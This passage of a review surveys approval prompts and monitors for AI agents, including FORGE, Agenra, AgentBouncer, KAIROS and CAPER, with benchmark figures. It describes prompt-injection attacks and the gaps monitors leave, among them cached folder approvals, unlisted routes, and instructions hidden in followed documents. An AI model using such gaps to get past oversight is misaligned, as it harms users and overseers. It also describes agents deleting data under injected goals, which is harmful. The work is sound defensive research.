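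*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs with agents. The system exempts read-only actions from approval so that agents can diagnose a failed job quickly, and it also exempts edits inside the user's own workflow and data folders. Writes elsewhere in the home directory always need approval, for much the same reason that Claude Code protects certain paths. The developers settled on these rules after testing the system. Salerno and colleagues' respondents would probably accept these rules, since 81.3% were more willing to grant a permission when its scope was clearly limited.

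High approval rates are a poor argument for this position, though. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, so even if users always approve a kind of call, that isn't evidence that it's harmless.

Anthropic favours automated review. Its best argument is that when users are worn out by permission prompts, the alternative to a classifier is often no check at all. The payroll company Gusto, for example, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks entirely. Michael and Roesner object that a model's decisions are hard to predict and that users may have little say in them. They prefer rules that a program enforces the same way every time, provided that someone can make such rules easy to write.

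Zhong and colleagues want to ask users to make fewer decisions and give them better information for each one. They object that prompts show a command when the user needs to know its effects.

Better approval prompts seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 960 approval decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file that it put together from the raw invoices several steps earlier, but the file has an ordinary name and nothing in the request itself is wrong.

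Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

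Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step only reorganised that information and may have had no effect, since the interval for the difference included zero. Much of the useful information was about earlier calls that many harnesses exempt, such as reading the invoices and copying rows into a file. This is another reason to record exempt calls.

Even with the short description, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The tasks were different, and half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, while each tester got one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People who rarely see a bad request have little reason to keep looking for one. If this explains the gap, exempting harmless calls should make people more attentive to the rest, because a larger share of the remaining prompts would deserve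 a refusal. Yan's second group doesn't support this idea, but 18 actions may be too few to test it.

The better prompts also took twice as long to answer. Users are unlikely to spend half a minute on each of several dozen prompts in a session, so this approach needs another way to handle most calls. Wu and colleagues recommend running low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for risky ones with a preview of what they will change, and never allowing some actions. They present the benefit of previews as a hypothesis for others to test.

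A mixture still needs someone to decide which calls are low-risk, and a harness could try to learn this from the user's answers. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, a harness might propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may only show that the user was tired or in a hurry. Asking for confirmation doesn't fully answer this objection, because the user might approve the proposed rule for the same reasons.

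## Systems that check effects below the tool call

A user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A file in the project determines what this command deletes. In an example from *Shall We Approve?*, the command deletes only the build folder in one project, but deletes the source code and Git history in another. A person or classifier that receives only the command can't tell which will happen.

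A monitor at the tool call receives the tool name and arguments the agent declares. A monitor at the operating-system boundary receives the file operations and network requests that follow, including those from any script the tool starts. The lower monitor covers more activity, but each event carries less information about what the action means. A tool call might identify an action as paying an invoice, while the lower monitor receives a request to a web address with some data attached. Hempel and colleagues call this the semantic gap. Their rules can refer to a path, a destination or the data an event carries, but not to the role an argument plays in a particular tool.

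### Checking what the agent declares

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that works at the tool call. FORGE keeps a graph of the session's messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one may have influenced another. Users write their policy in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One rule blocks any action that sends something to an outsider and depends on both untrusted content and sensitive data. The graph records indirect influence, so the rule still applies when several steps separate a sensitive file from an email.

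FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that it intercepts every action the policy covers and the facts it records are accurate. It intercepts both tool calls made through the agent framework and requests made through certain network libraries, but gives no guarantee about code that communicates in other ways. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that every action the policy covers in a given installation goes through one of these routes.

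Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks. With only a simple defence that repeats the user's request to the agent, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy, which blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted content, the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. Both policies ran on the same monitor, so the share of tasks completed depended heavily on the policy. In a separate test, the check took a median of less than a millisecond.

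*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) also checks tool calls, but it uses the proof checker Lean to prove properties of the code that decides whether to allow them. Its policies state which actions the agent may take, on which resources and how many times. In the paper's main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. Agenra uses up the permission before the mail tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, since the email may have gone out anyway.

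Counting permissions this way makes them harder to edit. Suppose the first permission in a list allows one deletion of file B and the second allows one deletion of file A. Widening the first to cover either file can block calls that used to work. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, although it can now delete A twice. Agenra can check whether a revision preserves every sequence of calls that used to work. Of 51 revisions that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, it certified all 21 that preserve these sequences and none of the other 30.

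The proofs assume that each tool has only the effects its developer declared. They also depend on Python code that nobody has proved correct, and on the judgement of whoever approves a call. If a deployment tool overwrites a source file and its developer didn't declare that effect, the proofs don't cover the loss. Analysing the tool's code, as Adam and colleagues do, could confirm some declarations.

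### Fixed limits and fewer prompts

A sandbox enforces limits below the tool call, so it doesn't depend on how a tool is declared. It also lets a harness drop many permission prompts, because the operating system confines the command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure how often a confined command damages something it is allowed to reach.

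A fixed limit also can't adapt to the task. Adding a line to the shell's start-up file is correct if the user asked to add a folder to the command search path, but suspicious if the user asked for an updated README file. *AgentBouncer* uses this example to argue for a check that takes the task into account.

### AgentBouncer: a decision on each access

AgentBouncer, a prototype from November 2026, handles a tool call as follows:

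1. The agent calls a tool. AgentBouncer records the user's task, the call and the explanation the agent wrote for it.
2. While the tool runs, the kernel pauses each system call that concerns files, programs, processes or the network, and passes it to AgentBouncer. AgentBouncer turns it into an access request, which consists of an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the operation reads or writes.
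3. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision by its model on the same request during this task, and reuses it if there is one.
4. Otherwise it consults a preset profile. The default profile has 60 rules, all of which allow something that ordinary programs need, such as reading shared software libraries.
5. If no rule matches, it checks whether the model has already approved a whole folder that contains the resource.
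6. If that fails too, the model decides. It should refuse anything unsafe. For the rest, the less clearly the task needs the access, the more certain the model must be that it is safe. When it approves a request, it can extend the approval to a folder.
7. A refused system call fails as if the tool lacked permission. The tool can carry on, and the agent receives a note about any refusal by the model.

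A system call to open a connection usually gives only a numerical address and a port, so AgentBouncer sends network traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. The model then receives the full web address and the content of the request.

One test used a tool described as validating a patch (a file of code changes). The tool validated the patch but also tried to delete a system file containing group passwords. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent completed its task. A competing monitor, AgentSentinel, also classified the deletion as harmful, but it examines events after they happen, so it stopped the program only after the file was gone. In the full test, 24 attacks took complete effect even though AgentSentinel had stopped the process.

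The test set combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing them, for 340 attacks in all. Attackers could put instructions in the task, supply a malicious tool, plant a script on the machine or add code to the repository. The agent meanwhile worked on real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. *AgentBouncer* reports these results with GPT-5.6 Luna as both the agent and the deciding model:

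| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| Fixed rules on tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| A classifier on each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer's preset profile alone | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

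AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one access in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but few of those calls failed, because programs can often cope with a missing permission. For example, a command that lists files can print a user's ID number if it isn't allowed to look up the name. If a gate refuses the whole tool call, the program never gets the chance to do this.

The protection added about 47 seconds to a task that took a minute without it, and raised model fees by $0.0036, or 38%. AgentSentinel added 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost. A 47-second delay would annoy someone waiting for each answer, but it matters less for an agent working unattended.

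Most of the 36 successful attacks took steps that weren't clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file and doing nothing with it, so some of the 10.6% reflects disagreement about what counts as harm. In one group of attacks that tried to steal data, the model usually allowed the agent to read a configuration file but refused every attempt to upload it. A harness that exempts reads likewise relies on stopping the upload, but here the model also receives what the request would send.

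### Have the exemptions returned?

An ordinary task produces about 28,000 access decisions, and the model makes fewer than eight of them. The preset profile covers 96.7%, and remembered decisions cover another 3.3%. According to *AgentBouncer*, without these shortcuts the model's decisions would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. Almost every access therefore runs without a person or model judging it, which seems similar to how exempt tools run in an ordinary harness.

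Each rule in AgentBouncer's profile exempts only one kind of operation on one group of resources, whereas a harness that exempts a command by name exempts whatever the command does. If a familiar program tries to delete a file it shouldn't touch, the request matches no rule and goes to the model. AgentBouncer also checks every access it intercepts against its rules, so calling the model rarely doesn't reduce its coverage.

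The last row of the table shows what happened when the researchers removed the model and refused everything the profile's 60 rules didn't allow. None of the 340 attacks succeeded, so none could work using only what the rules permit. This suggests the exemptions are safe against these attacks, but the researchers wrote the rules partly by observing one kind of agent, and other attacks might need only permitted actions. The agent also became nearly useless, mostly because it could no longer save its changes, so a profile this strict is practical only if a model handles the exceptions.

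Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered decisions applies more directly to the cache. Unlike a harness with stored allow rules, AgentBouncer discards all remembered decisions when the task ends, so an approval to install software can't carry over to a later request to edit documentation.

A file can also change during a task, and an earlier approval to run it then covers a version that nobody has judged. *AgentBouncer* acknowledges this but argues that the new version would need further access to do harm, and that the system would check that access. This is reasonable, provided that no rule or approval already covers the access.

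Extending an approval to a folder is riskier because it covers files the model has never considered. It is like clicking "don't ask again", except that a model makes the choice and the approval expires with the task. The model's instructions allow folder-wide approval only if everything in the folder is equally safe. In one run, however, the model approved a harmless read of processor information and extended the approval to a large system folder. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting in that folder, and AgentBouncer allowed the read without calling the model.

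Cached decisions accounted for two of the 36 successful attacks, and in this one the setting revealed little. The model had also approved the same read in other runs when it could decide. So exemptions have returned at the lower level, but they are narrower and temporary, and they did little damage in this test. Broad approvals would have more time to accumulate in a longer task.

### KAIROS: effects that wait for a decision

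AgentBouncer must decide whether to allow each system call before it proceeds, when the evidence may still be incomplete. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a repository. One step in the guide is to add a script that Git will run at every commit. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing all of them would break ordinary work, but it may not be apparent that a script is malicious until it runs.

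Their monitor, KAIROS, can postpone the decision. The agent runs in a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, and its file changes and network requests have to pass the monitor to get out. For each one, KAIROS applies a written policy:

1. If a rule forbids the effect, KAIROS refuses it.
2. It checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a web address, come from a source that the policy trusts.
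3. It checks whether the destination may receive the data.
4. If both checks succeed, it releases the effect. Otherwise it defers the effect to what the researchers call an oracle, which can be a person or another model.

While a file change waits for the oracle's decision, KAIROS applies it to a copy that only the agent can use. It can also hold a network request that changes something and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, as when it downloads a page, the oracle has to decide before the request goes out.

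In the repository example, KAIROS holds the new script while the agent continues. The agent commits its work, the script runs and tries to send out the user's private key, and the policy blocks the attempt. The oracle uses this evidence to discard the script before it reaches the user's real files. A classifier that reviewed the original edit would have had to predict what the script would do.

| Test set | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, KAIROS | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, KAIROS |
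|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (629 attacks) | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, open-ended tasks (560 attacks) | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, attacks rewritten to defeat the defence (389) | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The oracle keeps the completion rates this high, as the earlier comparison with a stricter version of KAIROS showed. In harmless AgentDojo runs, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the oracle wrongly refused one of the effects it received. The oracle's decisions increased the use of tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) by 17.7%, or by 33.6% under attack. The boundary itself adds negligible delay.

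These attack rates don't test the virtual machine boundary, because the benchmarks simulate their tools inside a single program and no effect crossed that boundary. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to turn each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor, and their policies labeled which tools were reversible and which argument named the destination. A deployed KAIROS would get file operations and web requests without those labels, and would probably have to send more decisions to the oracle. Hempel and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

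KAIROS also exempts changes to the agent's temporary files and installed programs inside the virtual machine from its checks. This meets the condition for a sound exemption as long as the virtual machine stays isolated, because nothing the agent does there can affect anything outside it without passing the monitor.

KAIROS reuses past decisions less than AgentBouncer does. When the oracle releases an effect, the decision covers only that effect, and the monitor defers the next one that uses the same untrusted value. This caution is probably consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, but it lowers agents' success rate. In the open-ended tasks under attack, agents kept 90% of their success rate when they had to continue past one held effect, and 62% when there were two or more. Hempel and colleagues suggest that one release could cover later effects with the same origin and destination,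 which would save work by reintroducing the reuse of past decisions.

### CAPER: run the command, then decide

CAPER, the October 2026 prototype that *Shall We Approve?* describes, lets a shell command finish before judging it:

1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records the system calls and keeps the output from the agent.
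3. It condenses the record into a short report of what changed, which connections the command attempted, what it printed and whether it read any passwords or keys.
4. A model compares the report with the user's request. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, the user asked for a database migration, but the project's migration command also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command because the user had requested exactly that command. CAPER's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

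The evaluation used two test sets. SABER has 682 tasks in which the obvious way of fulfilling a request causes harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of those 102 tasks is paired with a harmless one that has the same request and command, so a gate that judges only the text cannot distinguish the two.

| Gate | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
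|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The second test set favors CAPER because the researchers built it around harm that the command's text conceals. SABER is a fairer comparison, and CAPER's advantage on it is smaller but still clear. The auto mode figures come from a GLM agent with an OpenAI classifier, so they don't measure Anthropic's own models.

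Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS also records a command's changes, but it shows them to the agent afterwards, and the agent can undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 hidden-harm tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. Zhong and colleagues also want a person to review the changes before they become final, but this automated comparison doesn't seem to include that step. Even so, the result is a reason to show the recorded changes to someone other than the agent that chose the command.

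The twins also help explain why approvers fail. Without the report, CAPER's model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With observed effects, it blocked 1.0%. Prediction made the approver cautious about everything, and it needed observed effects to tell harmful tasks from their harmless twins. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues gave checkers the missing rules, both kinds of error fell.

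Running the command first adds little time or expense. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. The snapshot and tracing added half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Model fees rose from $0.017 to $0.019 per task.

CAPER reviews every shell command but leaves file edits to the harness, so it would not have examined the exempt edits in Ji and colleagues' experiment. *Shall We Approve?* justifies this by noting that an edit states its change openly, unlike a command. That is a good reason to watch commands more closely, but someone still has to read the edit. CAPER also drops about 99% of the system-call record before the model receives it. The report includes a count of what was omitted, so the gap is at least visible to the model.

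### An inventory of every route

Some agents click on windows, type commands, call web services, run scripts and use MCP servers, so they might be able to cancel the same job from the shell, on the cluster's web page or through its API.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) proposes that a company first list the places where effects become permanent, such as its document store or mail server, and then work backwards to every button, command, address, script and tool that can reach them. Software treats this inventory as a map and tests whether removing the authorization checkpoint would cut every listed route. If any route survives, it bypasses the checkpoint and the inventory fails.

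When the agent requests an action, the system translates it into a common description of the effect, including who is acting, on what and for which recipient. The system applies the policy to this description, so a click and a command with the same effect get the same decision. An approval, however, is valid for only one route. If the agent switches from the window to the command line, the system cancels the approval and checks again, because the two routes may have different default settings.

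The system also repeats its checks at execution time and blocks the action if the target or the user's permission has changed since approval. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted something close to this for remembered decisions. If the service then fails to return a valid receipt, the system reports the outcome as unknown rather than failed, and it doesn't carry out the same request again.

Zhu and Wang built an example with 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, which made 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios in two versions of the software, and every one ended as their specification required. The system also rejected all 24 inventories they had deliberately damaged. In a comparison of simplified designs, a gate on a single interface would have classified only a third of the scenarios correctly. One policy shared by all interfaces would have classified 83% correctly, and all its errors would have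 been in cases where the route, the state of the target or the session's history mattered.

Because Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the correct answers, these results show that the software follows its specification, but they aren't error rates for real agents. The proof covers only routes in the inventory, so a company that overlooks a route gets no protection on it, and the revised count of paths in *Governed MCP* shows how easily that happens. The design also excludes free-form shell commands, because nobody can list their effects in advance. It therefore suits office software better than a programming agent, which needs a monitor at the operating-system boundary.

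### Unwanted effects and remote services

Even a perfect record of effects doesn't show whether the user wanted them. Deleting a folder may be what the user asked for, or it may do serious harm. AgentBouncer, KAIROS and CAPER all leave this judgement to a model, which can be wrong. The rewritten attacks that still succeeded against KAIROS targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. Written permissions don't remove the problem either. Shivakumar and colleagues point out that their monitor can't enforce a requirement missing from the application's policy.

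Effects on remote services are even harder to check, because a local monitor can observe the request but not what the service does with it. Each system would handle the cancellation of job 4127 differently.

CAPER runs a command only once. With the network off, as in the tests, the cancellation would fail and the user's job would keep running even if the model approved the command. If the company let the command reach the cluster, the job would be cancelled before the model decided, and restoring the container wouldn't bring it back.

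AgentBouncer would decide before the request left the machine. Its model would probably receive the job's number in the request's address or content. But like Anthropic's classifier, the model doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, so it would have no record of who owns the job.

KAIROS could hold the request and then act according to the company's policy. If the policy named the cluster as a trusted source that may receive such requests, KAIROS would treat every job number in the cluster's listing as trusted. It would then release a request to cancel any listed job, whoever owned it, without consulting the oracle. If the policy did not name the cluster as trusted, KAIROS would defer the request and give the oracle any earlier lines that mention 4127, including the one that names the owner.
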